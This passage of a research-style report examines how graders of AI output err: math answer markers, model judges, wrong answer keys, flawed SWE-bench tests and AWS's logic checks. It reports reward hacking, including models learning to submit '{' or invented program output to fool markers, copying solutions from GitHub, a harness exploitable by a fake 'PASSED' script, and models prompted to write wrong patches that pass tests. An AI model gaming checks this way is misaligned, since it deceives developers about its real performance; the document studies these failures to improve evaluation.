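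The 93.0% partly reflects the choice of tests, though. Half of all the pairs were changes to whitespace and punctuation, and this marker rejected 37.2% of them. It rejected a similar share of the rewritten sets, 37.5%, but there were only 634 of those. A benchmark made up mostly of sets would produce a very different breakdown.

The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer, but on 12.7% of the pairs it crashed, ran out of time or could not read the input. It returned no verdict on any of the 2,062 unreduced fractions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an unreduced fraction as its example of a false rejection, in which a marker rejects 12/36 because the key has 1/3.

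If the training program gives no reward when the marker crashes, a crash has the same effect on the model as a rejection. The developer still needs to tell them apart, because fixing a crash means improving the code that reads answers, while fixing a mistaken rejection means improving the code that compares them. Counting crashes as rejections can also make a bad marker look good, since a marker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have made no false acceptances.

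The cascade did make false acceptances, because of how it compares numbers. It accepts an answer if

|answer − key| / |key| ≤ 0.0001.

The cascade accepts an answer if its relative difference from the key is at most 0.0001. It therefore rejects 1,001 when the key is 1,000, a relative difference of 0.001, but accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. For a key of 250,000, it would accept any answer within 25. In Xin's tests, the cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers when the key was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when the key was 10,000 or more. The overall false acceptance rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold.

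Some tolerance is justified. Under this rule, the grading program in Anthropic's example would have accepted "96.12", which it rejected because the key had "96.124991…". But a tolerance that suits measurements can let wrong counts pass. Requiring an exact match whenever the key is a whole number would remove most of these errors, though it would also reject some correct answers when the key has been rounded to a whole number.

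Xin's audit shows which errors these programs can make, but not how often they make them in practice. Models do not add stray line breaks as often as Xin did, and the programs ignore a full stop placed after the box. Xin also did not train any models or estimate the effect on any model's benchmark score.

### Markers and real answers

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured false rejections of answers written by a model. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted more than 250,000 problems four times each, and Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program, marked the answers. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required box. Two language models then reviewed the rejected answers, and the researchers counted an answer as right only if both models judged it right. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers checked 200 of those 87,000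 by hand and disagreed with one.

The abstract of *TinyV* gives this figure as a share of all the model's answers, which makes the marker sound much worse than it was. The model wrote over a million answers, and the marker wrongly rejected less than 9% of them. Its recall was about 90% at best.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, which a program built to compare formulas handles badly. Formatting came second, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality, came third. Whitespace was therefore a smaller part of the problem here than in Xin's tests.

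Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared three rule-based markers on answers to problems from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the reference, after confirming on 1,000 examples that these closely matched human judgments. All three markers had a precision of at least 99%, but the simplest, which mostly compares characters, had an average recall of 86%, dropping to 78% on the hardest dataset. The other two had an average recall of 92% to 93%. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall ranged from 35% to 58%.

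One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. Another gave a formula in full where the key used the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues say this is because only the stronger models solve the problems with complicated answers, which the markers are most likely to misread.

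A model judge can recognize that 45° equals π/4. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a small language model reconsiders only the answers that the rules reject. This raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. Xu and colleagues got a similar gain, from 51.8% to 54.5%, by adding their own small judge. They chose training problems on which the rules were known to reject correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary problems.

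The danger with judges is that they may accept wrong answers. Huang and colleagues trained a judge specifically for marking, and it did better than the original on a fixed set of answers. But about 450 rounds into training a model against it, rewards suddenly rose while real accuracy fell. The model had learned to submit a lone `{` or a long string of gibberish, which the judge accepted. On a second dataset, training with this judge produced a final score of 55.5%, below the 58.7% from the rules alone.

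The researchers then tried such tricks on other judges. Larger judges were usually harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics still accepted 18.9% of answers consisting of an empty symbol such as `{`. Judges that give a verdict without writing out any reasoning resisted nearly all the tricks, and a model trained against one of them did not learn to exploit it. A developer who adds a judge to recover wrongly rejected answers therefore has to test it on nonsense as well as a fixed set of ordinary answers.

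### How marking errors affect training

A common training procedure, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. The marker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the procedure calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts and two are right. With correct marking, the right attempts each get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the marker rejects one of the right attempts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The accepted attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58, so training discourages the rejected right answer as much as each of the two wrong ones.

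Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and two are correct. If the marker rejects both, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Early in the training runs that Xu and colleagues examined, Prime Verifier marked every attempt wrong on about 50% of the problems, although every attempt was actually wrong on only about 35%.

The simplest way to analyze such errors is to treat them as random. Cai and colleagues give the marker two error rates, ρ₀ for the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and ρ₁ for the chance that it rejects a right one. A right answer gets an average reward of 1 − ρ₁, and a wrong one gets ρ₀. If the marker had the refund checker's rates of 40% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, these averages would be 0.95 and 0.40. Training would still favor right answers, but by 0.55 instead of 1.

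Someone who knows both rates can remove this bias on average, by replacing each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

In the example, an accepted answer now earns 1.09 and a rejected one −0.73. Right answers average (0.95 × 1.09) − (0.05 × 0.73), which is 1, and wrong answers average 0. Cai and colleagues derive one correction that works this way and another that needs only the false rejection rate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a small set of answers with known labels.

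The denominator, 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, also determines the direction of learning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues show that in their model of training, random errors only slow learning when the denominator is positive. If it is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones and the model gets worse. Few markers are that bad, but in practice even random errors can do more lasting harm than the theory predicts. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, in experiments on school-level problems, more attempts per problem did not close the gap in accuracy that the errors had caused.

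Real marking errors are mostly systematic. A marker that rejects an answer for containing a full stop will do so every time, and a model under training can learn to avoid what the marker wrongly rejects or produce more of what it wrongly accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always work out the true answer. They put a different fault into the marker for each training run and measured how many sums the model got right afterward.

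| Fault in the marker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
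| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Consistent false rejections did almost no lasting damage, because the models stopped using the symbol and then learned normally. This held even when the marker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language-detection program to misidentify the language. But if a marker rejects every answer in one area of mathematics, the model cannot avoid the rejections by answering differently, so it cannot learn that area at all.

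Consistent false acceptances were much worse, and how much harm they did depended on what the model had to do to get them. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the models opened with it and then did mostly sound arithmetic. Soon nearly every attempt was rewarded, which left little to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. When "python" triggered them, the models wrote something that resembled a computer program and made up its output. Training rewarded the invented numbers, and the models lost the arithmetic ability they had started with.

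A marker's error rate before training does not reliably predict how accurate the trained models will be. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even if the marker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another test, they halved the range of near misses that the marker accepted by allowing only those on one side of the true answer. The marker made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

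The tolerances in the table are far looser than the 0.0001 in Xin's cascade. Egashira and colleagues also tried 0.0001 with a third model, which had already had some training in following instructions. Its accuracy stayed flat throughout at that tolerance and fell with looser ones. Long decimal sums are a hard case for a tolerance because a small slip often gives a nearly right answer. A fault that affects whole numbers only when they are 10,000 or more would probably matter less on ordinary school problems, where most answers are smaller.

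Where accuracy had only stalled, using a perfect marker at every tenth step recovered most of the loss. Preventing the collapse with "python" required using one at every second step. Developers seldom have a perfect marker, and those who train models to write code face a similar problem with faulty software tests.

### When the key is wrong

A marker that compares answers perfectly will still reject a right answer if the answer key is wrong. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *TheoPhysEval*, which tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts had supplied both the problems and the solutions. Many of the answers were formulas, so the researchers added specific values to the questions to make the answers numerical. For example, an agent that had derived a formula for how fast axions (hypothetical particles) turn into light had to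 calculate the rate for two given masses. This avoided most of the difficulty of recognising equivalent expressions.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several of the problems wrong. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each case the model's answer matched the corrected key. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The researchers also found that two questions did not fully specify their conventions, so they changed the key to accept more than one answer.

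Investigating disagreements between the model's answer and the answer key is a good way to find wrong keys, but it misses cases where both are wrong in the same way. Such cases should be rare here, because the answers are hard to guess and two independent mistakes would seldom lead to the same number. But some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so their mistakes may not be independent of the model's.

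FrontierMath, a larger mathematics benchmark, had many more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, which left 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that models' scores rose after the update but their ranking stayed broadly the same. The old version was therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how many problems they could solve.

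Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve, because they cause a larger share of the rejections. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and wrong answers never match the key. If a model solves 60% of the problems, the marker rejects 43% of its answers, and only 7% of those rejected answers are actually correct. If a model solves 98%, the marker rejects 6.9% of its answers, and 71% of those are actually correct. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade answers to leading physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, and found both broken evaluations and models close to the maximum score.

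In training, a wrong answer key rewards a wrong answer every time the problem comes up. Some researchers had nevertheless reported that models learned almost as well from keys that were all wrong as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trace this result to marking errors. The supposedly wrong keys were a language model's answers that a marker had rejected, and at least 16% of them were right. In some cases the problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In others the marker had failed to recognize an equivalent expression.

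Zhu and Kang trained a model using only wrong answer keys. Its accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with correct keys, and no better than if the marker had rewarded any answer in a box. When only a tenth of the keys were wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower. With half the keys wrong, even the best correction method they tried left accuracy more than 3% below the result with correct keys. One of the methods they tried, by Cai and colleagues, assumes that errors occur at random, but whether a key is wrong depends on the problem.

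These wrong answer keys came from the same model that Zhu and Kang then trained, so training rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. Keys made of random numbers did far more damage, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. Ordinary human errors also reduce accuracy. The researchers hand-checked the answers to 600 examples from a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correcting. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

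## Software tests used to grade AI-written code

Programmers can solve the same problem with entirely different code, so no answer key can list every correct program. Graders instead use software tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests check only the cases their author thought of, and they sometimes depend on how the author expected the code to be organized.

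The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench, takes its tests from 12 open-source Python projects. Users of these projects report bugs and request features in short texts called issues. A developer then submits a change that resolves the issue, along with new tests. SWE-bench turns each such change into a task:

1. It returns the project to its state just before the change.
2. It gives the model the old code and the text of the issue, but not the tests or the developer's solution.
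3. The model writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.
4. The grading program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes with the developer's patch. The second set passes on both, and shows whether the model has broken something that used to work. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The tests therefore act as the specification. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that developers write such tests to confirm that one particular patch works, but SWE-bench uses them to judge any patch from a model that has seen only the issue.

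### Three tests that fit one developer's patch

One SWE-bench task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task is to make pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program's structure, read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The developer's patch added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the issue describing the task never mentions it. If a model solves the problem with a function of any other name, the import fails and the tests stop with an error before checking any diagrams.

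Another task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division matters. According to the issue, the function missed the root 0 in equations such as *x*⁵ = 289 modulo 17, where 0 is a solution because 289 is divisible by 17. The developer's change fixed this along with two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three. The model is given only one of the three reports, so it can fix exactly what the issue describes and still fail the tests.

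Tests can also be too weak. A task from Django, a framework for building websites, involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts it only as text. The developer's patch converts the password to text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI knew in 2024 that some SWE-bench tests were unfair. It had expert software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), this review measured whether tests might reject a valid patch, but not whether they might accept a wrong one. Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 were flawed, basing the estimate partly on the fact that three people had checked each problem.

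OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review. At least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required solutions to match details of the developer's code, as in the pylint task. In 26, the tests checked for behavior the description didn't ask for, as in the SymPy task. The other seven had various faults.

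OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct patches cause failures, so they are unusually common in this sample, and the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the 500 (16.4%) would be flawed, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. The sample also underrepresents problems with weak tests, because a model is more likely to pass those every time.

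A much smaller check found few false rejections. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small, and the maintainers judged particular patches, whereas OpenAI's engineers judged whether the task was fair. A patch can be wrong even if the test that rejected it was unfair.

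If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the developer's patch or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks, so that material must have been in their training data. A test that is too strict favors a model that has memorized the original patch over one that works out a different correct solution.

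OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead.

### The same faults in its replacement

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages, and people wrote a list of requirements for each task to supplement the issue. These requirements should have prevented many of the unfair rejections. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, though, a LessWrong post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was overly lenient tests, many of which barely checked what the task had asked for.

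OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews then examined those tasks. In the first, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers looked at each task, and they marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

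In the preceding eight months, the best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken and a broken task rejected every answer, no model could have scored more than 70%. If 30% were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 75 of the roughly 219 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one.

Lenient tests are one explanation. OpenAI's engineers judged them to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. Even 69 tasks would not account for all 75. Models could also guess an unstated requirement, reproduce the original patch from training data, or look it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding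 that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior when they repaired the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. On 351 of the tasks it solved, one leading model had copied the developers' solutions word for word from GitHub, which hosts the projects. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

The repair took 23 engineers 404 hours. The team changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original benchmark. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the changes affected only the files that control grading, such as scripts that ran a project's entire test collection when only a few tests mattered. The most common fault in the tasks themselves, with 141 cases, was tests that required something missing from the instructions.

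In one of these tasks, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. The test included an application whose name could not be read, and required the program to list it as `Sample`. The models reported `Sample.app`, which was a reasonable answer given the instructions. The engineers kept the test and added the missing rule to the instructions. Then a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's patch, wrote a solution from the new instructions to confirm that they were sufficient. No model had solved this task before the repair, and all five tested afterward did.

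Dan and colleagues also found faults in the program that ran the tests. In 44 runs by two models, it failed to install the hidden tests because the model had edited a file that the tests also changed, as any correct solution had to. The program marked these patches as failed without testing them. It also graded each patch in the environment where the agent had worked, so an agent could get full credit by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED", without changing the project's code. The new version grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project.

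On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and each task was solved by at least one leading model, so few tests can still be rejecting all correct solutions. The scores are much weaker evidence of how often tests accept wrong code. The engineers did little to repair lenient tests, adding a test condition to one task and discarding 33 others. In one discarded task, the tests for a new cache (a temporary store of data) checked only how the code handled errors, so code that stored nothing could pass.

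### Wrong patches that pass

Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified to estimate how many wrong patches it had accepted. They used a language model to generate tests for parts of the code that the original tests never ran. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch them. They applied the new tests to 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place, and its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

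These figures depend on the new tests being fair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu's team found new tests tied to the developer's patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. Some of the remaining judgments are debatable. The stronger Django test uses a number instead of text as the password. The developer's patch handles this, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't include it as a requirement. OpenAI might have classed that as a test of unrequested behavior.

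METR showed four project maintainers 296 AI-written patches without revealing who had written them, and asked whether they would accept each one into the project. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written patches that the projects had in fact accepted. Some of the AI patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, so the tests were right to pass them. The models dated from late 2025 or earlier and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer normally would.

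In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches that would pass a task's tests, then ran each patch against the real tests. The model had up to three rounds, and in later rounds it could use the logs of its failed attempts. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported that 14 of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks (28.5%) accepted an incorrect patch.

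Rajan has since corrected the figure to 22.4%, or 11 tasks. In the first version, Rajan had not checked that the supposedly wrong patches behaved differently from the developer's. On three of the 14 tasks, Claude had tried to write wrong patches, but the only ones that passed were equivalent to the real fix. The older figure still circulates, and RoboBugBench repeated it in October.

Even the corrected figure depends heavily on definitions. It is 16.3% if only patches that a human reader judged to be hacks count, and 8.2% if a patch has to go wrong on an input that the issue mentions. The rate is higher with a stronger attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the tests on 28 tasks in one run when Rajan showed it part of the developer's patch, and on 32.0% of tasks without that help. The sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so none of these numbers is a good estimate for all 500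 tasks.

The first version of the paper also had evidence that weak tests were raising scores. Across 134 models, the pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on tasks with weak tests than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. When Rajan later labeled tasks at random, a gap that large appeared 8% of the time. Removing the three mistaken tasks reduced the original gap to 7.6 points. Labels from a stronger attacker gave a larger gap, but mostly because the tasks the attacker could cheat on were also the ones it could solve.

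Rajan then tried to repair the weak tasks with new tests written by a language model. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the developer's own correct patch. In one, the model had reversed the purpose of a function, and another called a function with the same argument twice. In a run that skipped checking the new tests against that patch, a model judge rated seven of the eight weak tasks under repair as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

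Rajan's own programs failed silently in two ways. In one case, a program read patches from a results file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 patches it used were not the ones Rajan had verified. In the other, a program applied only the parts of a patch that fitted the code and ran the tests anyway. Both failures affected the repair results in the first version.

The same method found weak tests in newer benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted 100 sampled tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2 twice each, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and on 23 tasks it produced a wrong patch that passed the tests. One task was to write a program that rewrites database queries, and the passing patch was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, and the patch rejected only the two used in the tests. On another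 35 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan could not determine whether it was correct.

Tests written specifically for a benchmark also have gaps. DeepSWE uses tests written by hand to accept any code with the requested behavior. *Veritas* (2026) deleted one block of edits at a time from DeepSWE's reference solutions, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks.

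An attack on a test shows what the test would accept, which may be very different from what models usually submit. Rajan examined 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five leading models and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. In a public collection of 5,016 records of an agent's work, meant for training other models, 324 (6.5%) had received credit for a wrong patch. Both counts are minimums based on verdicts from language models, with no human labels.

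### Training on weak tests

In the first version, Rajan measured the tests but not their effect on a model trained on them, and called for an experiment to measure that effect. Zhang (2026) ran one in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang registered the main predictions and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterward.

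The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extension called MBPP+ adds roughly 105 more tests per exercise. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, basing the reward on the original tests for one group and on the extra tests for the other. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated each version five times with different random seeds. Both groups then attempted 292 new exercises, which Zhang marked with the extra tests.

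The models trained on the weak tests ended up 0.20 percentage points behind. The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point maximum that Zhang had set in advance for a harmless loss. But training had improved the models by only about two points, so a 0.75-point loss would be more than a third of the benefit. The experiment rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but it doesn't show that weak tests have no effect.

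Weak tests had a much larger effect on the training scores, inflating them by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward and then failed the extra tests, and classed 47.6% as truly wrong. The rest included correct programs rejected by faulty extra tests, programs that failed on inputs that broke the exercise's own rules, and programs that ran out of time. Zhang first estimated the truly wrong share at 68.8%, then lowered it as the audit found more of these cases. Counting every program that failed the extra tests as wrong would have about doubled the number of wrong programs.

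These models fared much better than the arithmetic models that Egashira and colleagues trained with the "python" fault, where one simple trick worked on every problem. Zhang's weak tests accepted particular mistakes on particular exercises, and on the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. The model already made most of these kinds of mistake before training, and they did not become more common during training. This fits the theory that a marker will not make a model worse if it still favors right answers on average.

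Two other small models gave similar results on where the wrong rewards went and how many were for real errors. Zhang also trained both models for 800 steps and again saw no increase in rewarded mistakes, although the test could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them. None of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and the exercises were short. A larger model working on whole projects has more opportunities to find a shortcut, such as the table of 16 queries.

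Developers can find many of the weak exercises before training starts. Zhang drew 16 solutions to each exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The exercises where this happened most often were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the tests for just 18 of the 250 exercises would have removed about half of the disputed rewards. For some of those 18, the extra tests were the ones that needed repair.

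## Amazon's logic checks on chatbot answers

A software test covers one case at a time, but a refund or leave policy has to settle any combination of circumstances that a customer brings up. To check a chatbot's answers about such a policy, a developer can translate the whole policy into logic and have a program work out whether each answer follows from it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, sells a checker of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS says the checker detects correct responses with up to 99% accuracy.

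The logic is dependable, but language models translate both the policy and the chatbot's answers into it. If they mistranslate either one, the resulting proof is correct but doesn't match what the policy or answer actually says.

### From a policy document to a verdict

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how the service works. A developer uploads a document, such as an employee handbook, and the process then has six steps:

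1. A program splits the document into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables, such as the number of months someone has worked for the company, and rules that connect them.
2. The program combines the results into one set of rules, merging variables whose descriptions are similar.
3. People can read, test and correct the rules. This step is optional.
4. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models (three in the main tests) separately translate the exchange into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion.
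5. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, compares the translations. By default, the service accepts a translation only if all the models agree on its meaning.
6. The solver works out how the conclusion relates to the rules and premises.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example. A full-time employee who has worked for 18 months asks about parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The policy contains this rule:

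```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

In English, an employee is eligible if they are full-time and have worked for more than 12 months. The premises are that `isFullTime` is true and `tenureMonths` is 18, so the conclusion follows and the verdict is "valid". The other main verdicts are as follows.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the conclusion |
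| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | The rules and premises permit the conclusion but do not entail it |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict |
| Translation ambiguous | The models disagreed about what the text means |

Before it considers the conclusion, the solver checks for impossible cases, in which the assumptions contradict each other. In standard logic, contradictory assumptions entail every statement, so without this check two conflicting rules could make any answer "valid".

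The solver is deterministic, but the language model can translate the same sentence differently from one run to the next, so An and colleagues ran every test item three times.

Agreement among the models makes a translation error less likely but does not rule it out. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of "2 years" being translated as `tenureMonths = 2`. If all three models made that mistake, the service would report full confidence and treat a two-year employee as having worked there for two months. AWS recommends expanding the variable's description to include an instruction to convert years to months. Percentages can also be mistranslated, since "5%" could become 5 or 0.05.

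Rules can also lose part of their meaning in translation. Most people would take a 12-month requirement to exclude someone who has worked for three months, but the rule above does not cover such employees. If the chatbot promises one of them leave, the verdict is "satisfiable" instead of "invalid". AWS suggests several fixes for a policy that approves leave too freely, including adding the 12-month condition to the rule that grants it. That stops the wrong approval, but the developer also needs a rule that employees with 12 months or less do not qualify for the promise to be marked "invalid".

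### A park ticket for $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the service with an imaginary park's prices. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission in credits. Each credit is worth $1 but costs 60 cents, and credits come in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

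A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the $10 fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of credits | $0 | $9 |
| Remaining cash payment | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

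The senior can use at most 15 credits, because half of $38.125 is about $19 and the next pack would bring the total to 20. With 15 credits, the senior can get in with six cents left over. The rules do not determine whether the senior will buy credits, so the verdict is "satisfiable", and the service returns one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. Two older Claude models, used as judges, called the chatbot's answer valid. Both worked out the $35.75 but dismissed credits because the discount was smaller, without calculating the price with credits.

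The solver's verdict depends on how the first model read the policy, though. The rules limit credits to half of the admission, and they count the $10 fee as part of the admission. If the limit applied only to the discounted ticket, the senior could use only 10 credits and would pay $37.54. Or the park might charge tax on the full $38.125, including the part the senior covers with credits, and the total would be $35.94. Under either of these readings, the chatbot's "no" is right and the verdict should be "valid". The arithmetic is correct under all three readings, and only the park can say which one it meant.

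### What the 99% measures

AWS has used the 99% figure for several different measures. The launch announcement applied it to detecting correct responses. A blog post from the same day, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), called it "verification accuracy" without defining the term. A later post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, defines it as the share of verdicts that are correct when the translation is unambiguous, which excludes every case in which the models disagreed.

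An and colleagues use yet another measure, which they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (false approvals / all decisions).

The researchers tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents. About two-thirds of the answers were right. Most of the others were right answers that the researchers had altered, for example by removing a condition or changing a yes to a no. Nobody had corrected the rules that the service extracted from the documents. The researchers ran each item three times, which produced 1,689 decisions.

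The service approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. But about 1 in 18 of the approved answers was wrong, a precision of 94.4%. The service approved 169 of the 1,131 right answers, a recall of 14.9%, so it missed 85% of them by the ordinary meaning of "detecting correct responses".

| | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
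|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three model judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One model judge, extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | none | 0% |
| Approve everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% |

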